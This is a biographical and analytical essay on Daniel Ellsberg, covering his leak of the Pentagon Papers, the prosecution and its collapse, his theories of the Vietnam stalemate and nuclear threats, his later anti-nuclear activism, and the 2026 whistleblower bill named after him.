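During these meetings Ellsberg warned Kissinger how the clearances above top secret he was about to receive would affect him. At first, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would feel like a fool for having written about policy without this information. After about two weeks he would forget that he had ever lacked it, and would think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how often the information was wrong.

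Ellsberg warned Kissinger that he would find it hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. He would listen to an expert and wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said that question was so hard to answer that officials eventually stopped listening. They also had to lie to outsiders to protect secrets, so they focused on what they wanted an outsider to believe and stopped assessing what he said. Kissinger might become "something like a moron", Ellsberg told him, unable to learn from people with far more experience.

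This account comes from Ellsberg, who published it more than thirty years later. *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review of the memoir in The Nation, calls his understanding of his relations with others "at least open to question". The argument does not depend on his exact words. It extends his 1961 article on how people judge the quality of their information. An official who overrates secret reports will give too little weight to someone who has spent years in Vietnamese villages.

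### The decision to copy

In August 1969 Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger, told Ellsberg that Nixon would mine Haiphong harbour and bomb Hanoi before the 1972 election. Most Americans, including many opponents of the war, believed it was ending, and Ellsberg had no document to prove otherwise.

A week later he attended a pacifist conference at Haverford College in Pennsylvania. On 27 August he joined a vigil in Philadelphia for a man about to go to prison for refusing the draft. At first he feared his colleagues would hear of it and think he had gone mad, but by the end of the morning he was handing leaflets to drivers. The next day he heard a talk by Randy Kehler, another draft resister, who said his friends were in prison and he was "very excited" that he would be invited to join them very soon. Ellsberg went to an empty men's room and sobbed for more than an hour. Then he asked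 himself what he could do to help end the war now that he was ready to go to prison.

In September he read the earliest volumes of the secret history, which he had left until last because he thought they mattered least. He found that advisers had warned every president since Harry Truman that his approach would probably lead to stalemate. Each president had carried on anyway and misled the public about the prospects. This undermined the assumption behind Ellsberg's whole career, including his work on the nuclear war plan, that leaders would make better decisions if someone inside the government gave them better information. He decided that only pressure from Congress and the public could change a president's course.

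The same volumes changed his moral view of the war. The United States had paid for most of France's attempt to reconquer Vietnam, and then supported a South Vietnamese government that refused to hold the national elections agreed at Geneva in 1954. McNaughton had once wondered whether the Americans were fighting on the wrong side. Ellsberg now concluded, "We were the wrong side." American documents are better evidence of American aims than of what the Vietnamese wanted. In Senate testimony that he reprinted in *Papers on the War* (1972), Ellsberg said that most South Vietnamese were neither committed communists nor committed anti-communists.

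On 30 September Ellsberg read that the Army had dropped murder charges against Special Forces soldiers accused of killing a Vietnamese agent. He saw the case as more of the official lying he had found throughout the study, and decided to make the study public. He asked Anthony Russo, a friend who had left RAND, for help. The next evening he carried the first volumes past RAND's guards in his briefcase. Russo's girlfriend, Lynda Sinay, let them use the photocopier at her advertising agency. During the first night she set off the alarm by mistake and two policemen knocked. Ellsberg covered the top-secret pages with a blank sheet. His thirteen-year-old son helped on a later visit.

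The study ended in March 1968, so it could not expose Nixon's plans. Ellsberg hoped it would make people suspicious by showing that four earlier presidents had deceived them. He also thought that Nixon might find it easier to leave Vietnam if he could blame the Democrats for the war.

By his own account, Ellsberg also copied papers on nuclear war planning, which he considered even more important. He meant to release them after the Pentagon Papers, because people were already dying in Vietnam. His brother Harry hid them in a landfill in Tarrytown, New York, where a tropical storm in 1971 washed away the hillside. Harry searched but could not find them. No copy has surfaced, so the accounts of their loss and contents rest on Ellsberg's word.

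### Why the war went on

In 1970, while trying to interest Congress in the documents, Ellsberg wrote several papers on why American policy had failed. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a former Kennedy aide, had described Vietnam as a quagmire that presidents entered one small step at a time, expecting each step to be enough. Ellsberg disputed this in a conference paper, *Escalating in a quagmire* (1970), and later in an essay on what he called the stalemate machine. He argued that presidents had usually known that the steps they chose were unlikely to win the war.

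The version in *Papers on the War* reduces their behaviour in a crisis to three rules:

1. Do not lose South Vietnam to the communists before the next election.
2. Avoid ten drastic measures, which range from bombing South Vietnam to using nuclear weapons, unless they are needed to satisfy the first rule.
3. Break as few of these limits as possible, but enough to make defeat within six months very unlikely. Within the limits that remain, do whatever gives the best chance of eventual victory.

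Suppose the government in Saigon is about to collapse. The president takes the mildest measure that will save it, and the immediate danger passes. Officials see the recovery as progress and become optimistic. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong then match the American effort, as intelligence agencies had predicted, and a new crisis begins. The president now has more prestige at stake, so he breaks another limit on American involvement.

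Ellsberg derived these rules from the decisions they were meant to explain, so their fit with those decisions is weak evidence. He also allowed the order of the drastic measures to vary. But the rules can account for the pessimistic advice that presidents received before escalating, which the quagmire theory has difficulty explaining. A letter writer in The New York Review of Books agreed that presidents rarely took the maximum measures and that advisers almost never promised victory without them, but thought that presidents had wanted a negotiated settlement and had not realized that a civil war could not end in compromise. Ellsberg denied that it was a civil war, because the United States had equipped and paid for one side.

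In his notes for a meeting in November 1970, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg asked why threats had worked against the Soviet Union over Cuba but bombing had failed against North Vietnam. He applied the reasoning of his blackmail lecture, now using "critical risk" for the chance of punishment above which the target should comply. Soviet leaders had a low critical risk because they stood to lose much less by removing the missiles from Cuba than from an American attack. Ellsberg contrasted this with North Vietnam, whose critical risk was high. To illustrate with invented numbers, if North Vietnam's leaders would lose 90 by giving up the war in the South and 100 from the full punishment, they should hold out until they are 90 per cent sure of being punished.

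He thought the United States had also been unable to make such punishment seem likely. In Cuba it could have destroyed the missiles quickly, and the public supported Kennedy. In Vietnam it wanted the North to withdraw people from the South, and bombers could not remove them. It never told Hanoi exactly what to do, partly because American officials disagreed. Johnson was also campaigning in 1964 against a wider war, which made his private warnings less believable.

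Ellsberg criticised strategic theorists for modelling conflicts as duels between two leaders and leaving out bureaucracy and public opinion. The criticism also applies to his own work of 1959 and 1960. Later research suggested that many of Kennedy's advisers had put the risk of nuclear war over Cuba near one in three. If so, Ellsberg thought, it was "culpably irresponsible" of them to have pressed on.

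His RAND note *Revolutionary Judo* (1970) describes how rebels in the village war, using very little force themselves, benefit from the government's use of force. A sniper fires a few shots, the government bombs his village, and the survivors turn against the government. The rebels gain in a similar way when a government suppresses its non-communist opponents.

### Publication

Ellsberg first looked for a member of Congress to release the study, because the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In November 1969 he took about a thousand pages to Washington to offer to William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright, Senator George McGovern and Representative Pete McCloskey all received copies, but none of them made the study public, according to POV's *In Context*. McGovern had seemed willing, but on 2 March 1971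 he told Ellsberg that he had consulted Senator Gaylord Nelson, who thought a presidential candidate could not release it, as Ellsberg relates in *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in "Secrets"*.

That month Ellsberg showed the study to Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter he had known in Vietnam. He let Sheehan take notes but asked him not to copy it. Sheehan copied it secretly while Ellsberg was away, and the newspaper worked on it for three months without telling him. According to The Intercept (2023), one editor told Sheehan that he was trying to get "the journalistic hydrogen bomb". The first articles appeared on 13 June 1971.

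The Pentagon Papers revealed that the United States had helped to undermine the Geneva settlement and had encouraged the 1963 coup in which South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was killed. They also revealed secret raids on North Vietnam before the Tonkin Gulf incident, and plans to bomb the North that officials discussed while Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint. The study draws mainly on Defense Department files and uses no interviews, so it is less reliable on what presidents privately thought. It does not cover Nixon's conduct of the war. Ellsberg withheld the four volumes on secret peace contacts from the newspapers because he did not want to disrupt negotiations.

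### The Supreme Court

The Nixon administration asked the *Times* to stop publishing. The *Times* refused, and on 15 June the administration obtained a court order to stop it. Ellsberg, who was hiding from the FBI, passed copies to *The Washington Post* and then to other newspapers, about seventeen of which also printed material.

On 30 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that the newspapers could continue publishing the study, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban before publication. The justices did not decide whether anyone had committed a crime by leaking or printing the study, and some in the majority suggested that the government might still prosecute.

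### The prosecution

A federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Ellsberg on 28 June 1971, the day he surrendered in Boston. At the end of December a second indictment replaced the first and added Anthony Russo as a defendant. Ellsberg now faced twelve charges of conspiracy, theft and violating the Espionage Act, which together carried up to 115 years in prison. The trial opened in January 1973, which some accounts mistakenly give as the date he was charged. Judge Matthew Byrne had dismissed an earlier jury after a long delay over wiretapping.

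No court had settled whether the Espionage Act of 1917 covered someone who gave secrets to the American press. The theft charges also raised the question of whether someone who copies documents and puts them back has stolen government property. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the study, the prosecutor objected. Judge Byrne ruled that Ellsberg's reasons were irrelevant to the charges, so Ellsberg could not explain them to the jury.

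After the leak, Nixon's aides set up a secret White House unit known as the Plumbers, because its job was to stop leaks. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, approved a covert search of the files of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding, provided that nobody could trace it. On 3 September 1971 a team led by Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy broke into Fielding's office to look for material that would discredit Ellsberg, but found nothing useful. In 1972 Hunt and Liddy helped organize the Watergate burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters.

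In April 1973, during the trial, Ehrlichman met Byrne twice and raised the possibility of Byrne becoming director of the FBI. Later that month Byrne made the Fielding burglary public. In May the government admitted that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap of Halperin's home telephone and that it could not find the records. On 11 May Byrne dismissed all the charges against both men because of government misconduct, and barred a new trial. The jury never reached a verdict, and no court decided whether the leak was legal.

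### Harm, loyalty and the end of the war

The government argued that publication would endanger peace talks, intelligence sources and relations with allies. Nixon called the publication "treasonable" on the day the first articles appeared, according to Democracy Now! (2001). Egil Krogh, who helped run the Plumbers, later said in a film excerpt broadcast by Democracy Now! that they had felt they were dealing with "a national security crisis". Kissinger was arranging a secret visit to China at the time and had reason to worry that foreign governments would doubt Washington could keep a secret. He made the visit in July as planned.

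At the trial, military officers testified that the documents could have helped a foreign power. The defence then discovered that prosecutors had withheld Defense Department analyses that found no damage from some of the volumes. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case before the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. His statement is strong evidence against the government's predictions, though it cannot measure any loss of trust among officials and allies.

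RAND (2023) still says that Ellsberg "smuggled" the study out. He had permission to read it but not to remove it for copying. Some of his colleagues had already turned against him in October 1969, when he and five other analysts published a letter calling for US withdrawal from Vietnam within a year. About seventy people at RAND responded. Although many agreed with the letter, nearly all were hostile because they feared for RAND's defence contracts. One told the six that they could put their own jobs on the line but "you do not have the right to lay mine there as well". Ellsberg replied that RAND owed its reputation to honest work by people like him.

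The objection applies more strongly to the leak, which was essentially why Ellsberg's closest friend, Harry Rowen, lost the presidency of RAND. Ellsberg had told Rowen nothing about it so that Rowen could truthfully deny knowing. Ellsberg believed that stopping the killing mattered more than loyalty to an employer or a president. When he surrendered, he told a reporter that he wanted to raise the issue of officials' personal responsibility.

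Ellsberg later claimed that the leak had helped end the war. It did not change Nixon's policy in the way he had hoped. Nixon mined Haiphong and bombed Hanoi in 1972, as Halperin had predicted, and easily won re-election. Ellsberg wrote that in early 1973 he would have said that all efforts to end the war had failed. His claim depends on the White House's reaction to the leak, which was to form the Plumbers. Their crimes contributed to Nixon's fall, and a weakened president could not resist when Congress cut off funds for bombing from August 1973.

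Each of those steps happened, but the leak was only one cause among several. American troops had already left Vietnam by the end of March 1973, Congress and the public were tired of the war, and Nixon's aides might have organized the Watergate burglary anyway. The leak cannot have shortened the ground war that Ellsberg was trying to stop in 1969, but it may have helped prevent renewed American bombing before the war ended in 1975.

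## Campaigning against nuclear weapons and secrecy, 1973–2026

After Judge Byrne dismissed the charges in 1973, Ellsberg had no prospect of working for the government again. He spent the next fifty years lecturing, writing and protesting, mostly against nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s he ran Manhattan Project II, a disarmament campaign by Physicians for Social Responsibility. In *Antinuclear & Antiwar Activism*, Ellsberg counted close to ninety arrests for non-violent civil disobedience, more than fifty of them over nuclear weapons. The sites included the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California and the Nevada Test Site. He had lost most of the nuclear papers he copied, so he argued from memory, officials' memoirs and declassified documents.

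### Threats as a use of nuclear weapons

In "Call to Mutiny", an introduction to the anti-nuclear collection *Protest and Survive*, Ellsberg (1981) argued that the United States had used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki, although most Americans believed that nobody had. He compared this to pointing a gun at someone's head in a confrontation, which uses the gun whether or not you pull the trigger. He wrote that every president from Truman to Reagan, with the possible exception of Gerald Ford, had considered starting a nuclear war or prepared to start one during a crisis or a conventional conflict, and he listed twelve examples. In most of them the opponent had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could not have been deterring a nuclear attack.

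One example was Korea in 1953. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that his government had discreetly let the communist side know it would not limit its choice of weapons if armistice talks failed. The armistice followed that July. But when State Department officials searched their files in 1965, they found only vague signals that China might have read as a nuclear threat, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told India's prime minister that the United States would probably step up its military effort, and assumed China would hear of it. In an article excerpted by History News Network as *Historian William I. Hitchcock schools policymakers*, Hitchcock argues that the prime minister never passed this on and that China had already made its concessions.

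Ellsberg wrote that his argument did not depend on whether such threats had worked, because presidents believed they had and so kept making them. The evidence on Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, supports this. In 1969 Nixon secretly warned North Vietnam of "measures of great consequence and force" unless it made progress towards a settlement by 1 November. The options his staff prepared in September included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railways. In October Nixon dropped the planned attack. He instead put nuclear forces on a secret worldwide alert, hoping to persuade Moscow that he might lose control, but North Vietnam did not give in.

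Ellsberg credited that autumn's antiwar demonstrations with stopping the attack, citing Nixon's memoirs. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, Nixon also worried that escalation would provoke a huge reaction from demonstrators. This was Ellsberg's best evidence that protest could restrain a president even when protesters did not know his plans.

The comparison with a gun does not fit every case on the list. Nixon's warning reached North Vietnam, but Eisenhower's order in 1958 to prepare nuclear weapons for the defence of Kuwait's oilfields was secret, so it could not work as a threat. Truman claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear ultimatum, but Ellsberg left this off the list, noting that no evidence supported it. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, states that Truman made no such threat.

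Perkovich was reviewing a book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied 210 attempts between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour by threatening force. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for states without them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both sides of this debate have drawn unjustified conclusions, because most studies do not properly account for how governments choose when to make threats. For example, the figures leave out states that give way before anyone threatens them.

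Ellsberg accepted that threats could work. He objected that the steps governments take to make them believable also make war more likely, a point he had made in his 1959 blackmail lecture. In 1981 he gave the example of the Persian Gulf, where the United States had sent nuclear-armed aircraft carriers to deter a Soviet advance. The carriers would be tempting targets in a war, and an attack on them might push a president into using nuclear weapons. The threats that had apparently succeeded also dated mostly from years when the Soviet Union could barely strike back. By the 1970s it could destroy the United States, so carrying out such a threat would be suicidal.

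### False alarms

Ellsberg also argued in *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026) that deterrence could fail even if neither government wanted war. Judith Ehrlich based the 29-minute film on an interview he recorded in November 2021. In 1979, American warning systems showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training simulation into them. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official who later became secretary of defense, heard about it after the military had discovered the mistake. According to Ellsberg, Perry said that he would probably have advised President Carter to fire 200 or 400 missiles at Soviet ICBMs.

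In 1983 a Soviet warning centre reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, put the chance of a real attack at about 50 per cent, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm because he feared an honest answer would make them launch. In the terms of Ellsberg's 1960 model, Petrov believed his superiors' critical risk was below 50 per cent. Ellsberg thought delegation made such mistakes more dangerous.

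Defenders of deterrence can reply that none of these alarms led to war. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that nuclear weapons are much use for coercion but still think they deter attacks. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald answers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that the historical cases in their book also show the limits of deterrence.

The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of a low risk than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding it in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test, but would face a 63 per cent chance of it in the next hundred. The record is also consistent with a much smaller risk, and Ellsberg had no way to measure the actual risk. Abolishing nuclear weapons might make conventional wars between great powers more likely. In 1981 he supported a gradual approach, with a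 freeze on new weapons, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and deep cuts leading eventually to abolition.

### Land-based missiles

Ellsberg wanted the United States to scrap its ICBMs before its other nuclear weapons. It has 400 of them in silos, and Russia knows where the silos are. If a president thinks incoming missiles are about to destroy the ICBMs, he has only minutes to launch them, and he cannot call them back. Bombers can take off and circle for hours while officials find out what is happening, and submarines at sea can wait because an enemy cannot find them. Without ICBMs there would still be false alarms, Ellsberg argued, but a president would have no reason to respond at once. Solomon (2026), in *Daniel Ellsberg vs. "Ordinary Insanity"*, recalls that he and Ellsberg called closing the silos the "single best option" for reducing the risk of nuclear war.

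A president might still want to act quickly for fear that a missile would destroy Washington before he could order retaliation. Ellsberg had long criticized the delegation of that authority, but he answered that the president could wait because other people could give the order.

Supporters of ICBMs argue that the silos give an enemy too many targets. To disarm the United States, Russia would have to fire hundreds of warheads at the American interior. If the silos were empty, it could destroy the bomber bases and the submarines in port with far fewer. Supporters also see the missiles as insurance in case someone learns to track submarines. A president would not have to launch on warning, they say, since submarines could retaliate even if the silos were destroyed.

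That last argument also supports Ellsberg's case, because missiles add little to deterrence if a president can safely let an enemy destroy them. He had no good answer to the argument about insurance. He called the submarines invulnerable, but nobody can promise they will stay that way for decades. Scrapping American ICBMs would also reassure Russian leaders less than American leaders. As Ellsberg pointed out in 1981, accurate missiles on American submarines can threaten silos too, so a false alarm in Moscow would remain dangerous as long as Russia kept its own ICBMs.

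He blamed the missiles' survival on arms companies, which spread jobs across many states and donate to politicians' campaigns. This may help explain why Congress keeps paying for the missiles, but it does not refute the military arguments for keeping them.

### Nuclear winter

The Joint Chiefs' 1961 estimates of 600 million deaths did not include any from smoke. In 1983 scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In *An Ordinary Insanity*, Ellsberg estimates that about 70 per cent of sunlight would be lost and predicts that 98 per cent of humanity would starve within a year. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law who knew him, remembers him making a rougher guess that 8 or 10 per cent of people would survive.

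The best-known recent estimate is lower. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, over 60 per cent of the world's population, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. They estimated more than 2 billion deaths for a war between India and Pakistan. The 5 billion figure assumes that 150 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. This is only one possible scenario, though researchers still use it, for instance in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026).

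The main scientific dispute is about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. Jon Reisner and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere, with milder effects on the climate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. The human response matters because famine deaths would depend partly on whether governments rationed food, kept up trade and found other sources of food.

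Ellsberg's figure of 98 per cent is therefore well above the leading published estimate, and he gives no calculation for it in the film. His claim that 600 million was too low is much stronger, because that figure left out Soviet retaliation and fire. It would be an underestimate even if the smoke had little effect on the climate.

### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, Ellsberg's colleague at RAND, had imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically kill everyone on Earth if an enemy attacked. Kahn used the idea to test theories of deterrence and did not think any government should build one. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had each built one without intending to, and that Russia had inherited the Soviet machine. He meant the whole system of weapons on alert, warning sensors, communications and people trained to obey launch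 orders. If either country set off its system, the smoke would starve most of the world, including its own people.

In Ellsberg's account, American leaders built their nuclear arsenal to make their threats of first use credible and, they hoped, to limit damage by destroying Soviet weapons first. Soviet leaders responded with a large arsenal of their own. Because American plans also aimed to kill them, they developed a system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if they were killed.

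Neither system is a doomsday machine in Kahn's strict sense, because people still have to decide to launch. Petrov's decision in 1983 shows how much that can matter. But Ellsberg could reply that Petrov prevented a disaster only by misleading his superiors, and that a safe system would not depend on such deception.

Nuclear winter also changes the result of his 1960 model. If smoke from a country's own attack would starve its people, striking first is as bad as being struck, so a leader in the model has no reason to launch. Ellsberg thought both governments were deceiving themselves by planning as if it were better to go first. But if the smoke were much less deadly than he believed, a leader might still expect to save lives by striking first.

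### Disclosure before a war

Ellsberg regretted his silence over Vietnam, so he urged officials who saw a president misleading the country into war to disclose documents before the bombing started, even if they might go to prison. During the 1991 Gulf War, according to Common Dreams, he wrote in his journal that "there is a time when silence is a lie".

This advice is hard to apply because an official usually has only plans before a war, and governments prepare for many wars they never fight. A leak might also wreck a negotiation or expose a bluff that would have kept the peace. Because of such risks, Ellsberg withheld the volumes on peace contacts from the newspapers in 1971.

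Ellsberg praised people who had taken similar risks. In *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, Ellsberg (2004) called Mordechai Vanunu, who had revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme, "the preeminent hero of the nuclear era". He defended Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst who gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Julian Assange, the WikiLeaks founder who published them. He also defended Edward Snowden, a contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. In 2012 Ellsberg helped found the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which supports journalists and their sources, and Snowden later joined its board.

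Many people who admired Ellsberg did not accept the comparison with Edward Snowden. Malcolm Gladwell argued in *The New Yorker* in 2016 that Ellsberg was an insider who leaked a history he understood, while Snowden took a mass of secrets he knew less well. Ellsberg replied in a letter that the magazine did not print, according to *The Nation* (2024). He wrote that both men had discovered unconstitutional policies, found that their superiors would not stop them and sacrificed their careers to tell the public.

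That is a good defence of Snowden's motives, but it does not answer the complaint about the quantity of material. The complaint applies even more to Manning, who copied hundreds of thousands of documents and could not have read them all. In 2011 WikiLeaks published diplomatic cables without removing the names of people who had spoken to American officials in confidence. Critics also contrasted Snowden's flight abroad with Ellsberg's surrender. Ellsberg thought Snowden was right to leave because Snowden would probably have been in jail, whereas Ellsberg had been free on bail and able to speak during his trial.

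### The Taiwan study

In 2021, aged 90, Ellsberg released another top-secret study that he had copied at RAND. Morton Halperin had written it in 1966 about the 1958 crisis in which China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, small Taiwanese-controlled islands near its coast. A version published in 1975 had large gaps, and Ellsberg supplied the missing pages.

They show how strongly American commanders pressed to use nuclear weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to start by dropping ten- to fifteen-kiloton bombs on Chinese airfields, according to The Intercept's *Why Daniel Ellsberg Wants the U.S. to Prosecute Him* (2021). If China did not stop, he expected to strike deep inside the country. He thought this would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan, and possibly Okinawa, but said the United States would have to accept it. Dulles warned that if the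 government shrank from using nuclear weapons when it needed them, it would have to rethink its whole defence policy.

Eisenhower did not give the commanders the immediate authority they wanted, and the crisis eased when China broke off its attacks. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), which draws on Chinese and Soviet archives, concludes that American nuclear threats were not needed to prevent escalation and did not stop China's leaders from pursuing their aims. Ellsberg released the study because he feared another war over Taiwan. He told the BBC that American war games appeared to predict that the United States would lose a conventional war, which would again raise the question of whether to use nuclear weapons first.

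Ellsberg also wanted the government to prosecute him. Courts do not let defendants charged under the Espionage Act argue that a leak served the public interest. Most plead guilty to avoid long sentences, so few appeals challenge the law. Savage (2021), in *New Leak by Daniel Ellsberg*, reported that Ellsberg would refuse a plea deal. He hoped to ask the Supreme Court whether using the law against people who inform the public violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

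The Justice Department never charged him. Savage's *How the Pentagon Papers leaker tried to get prosecuted* describes Ellsberg's disappointment. Ellsberg died of pancreatic cancer in June 2023 with the constitutional question still open. A year later Assange pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act charge in a deal that freed him, so that case did not settle the question either.

### The Ellsberg Act

On 12 March 2026 Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic representative from Michigan, introduced the Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act with six Democratic cosponsors. Ellsberg had supported an earlier version, which she proposed as an amendment to a defence bill, according to her office's *Tlaib Introduces Bill to Protect Whistleblowers and Journalists* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Freedom of the Press Foundation are among the supporters of the 2026 Act.

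The proposed *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* would limit the main leak provisions to foreign agents and people with official access to secrets, which would generally protect journalists. To convict someone of leaking, prosecutors would have to prove a specific intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Defendants could explain their reasons to the jury, which Ellsberg was not allowed to do in 1973. They would also have a defence if they had acted to expose lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public.

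The bill would not have removed all of Ellsberg's legal risk, because he was also charged with theft, which the bill does not address. Critics could object that the new defence covers exposing any broken rule, even a minor one, and does not require a court to weigh the leak's harm. The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Tlaib introduced it, and wtfvote.us' *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

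### Why officials obey

The same month, Bloomsbury published *Truth and Consequence*, a selection from the notebooks Ellsberg kept for fifty years after the leak. His son Michael and his assistant Jan Thomas edited it. Much of it concerns why decent people go along with terrible policies, a question that had troubled him since he met the nuclear planners. He thought officials become addicted to power and inside knowledge, and fear losing their colleagues' respect. "Power addicts; then it corrupts," he wrote. In *An Ordinary Insanity* he calls the result "ordinary evil", because anyone, himself included, can take part in it, often just by keeping silent.

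The book also connects the leak to a car crash in 1946 that killed Ellsberg's mother and sister. His father had been driving all night and wanted to rest, but his mother insisted on going on, and his father fell asleep at the wheel. Ellsberg came to believe that his sister would have lived if his father had refused. The Massachusetts Review's *The Most Dangerous Man in America* identifies this as the book's main addition to his earlier account of why he copied the Pentagon Papers. He worked out this explanation afterwards, and it cannot replace more immediate causes, such as his meeting with draft resisters in 1969, but it helps explain why he came to see obedience itself as dangerous.

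Reviewers generally admired *Truth and Consequence*. Ellsberg's website quotes Kirkus Reviews, which called it "resonant", and Publishers Weekly, which found it "a fascinating window into the inner life of a whistleblower". The Massachusetts Review also praised the book highly, but noted that although Ellsberg wrote that some secrets are legitimate and some leaks are wrong, he did not explain how an official should tell the difference.
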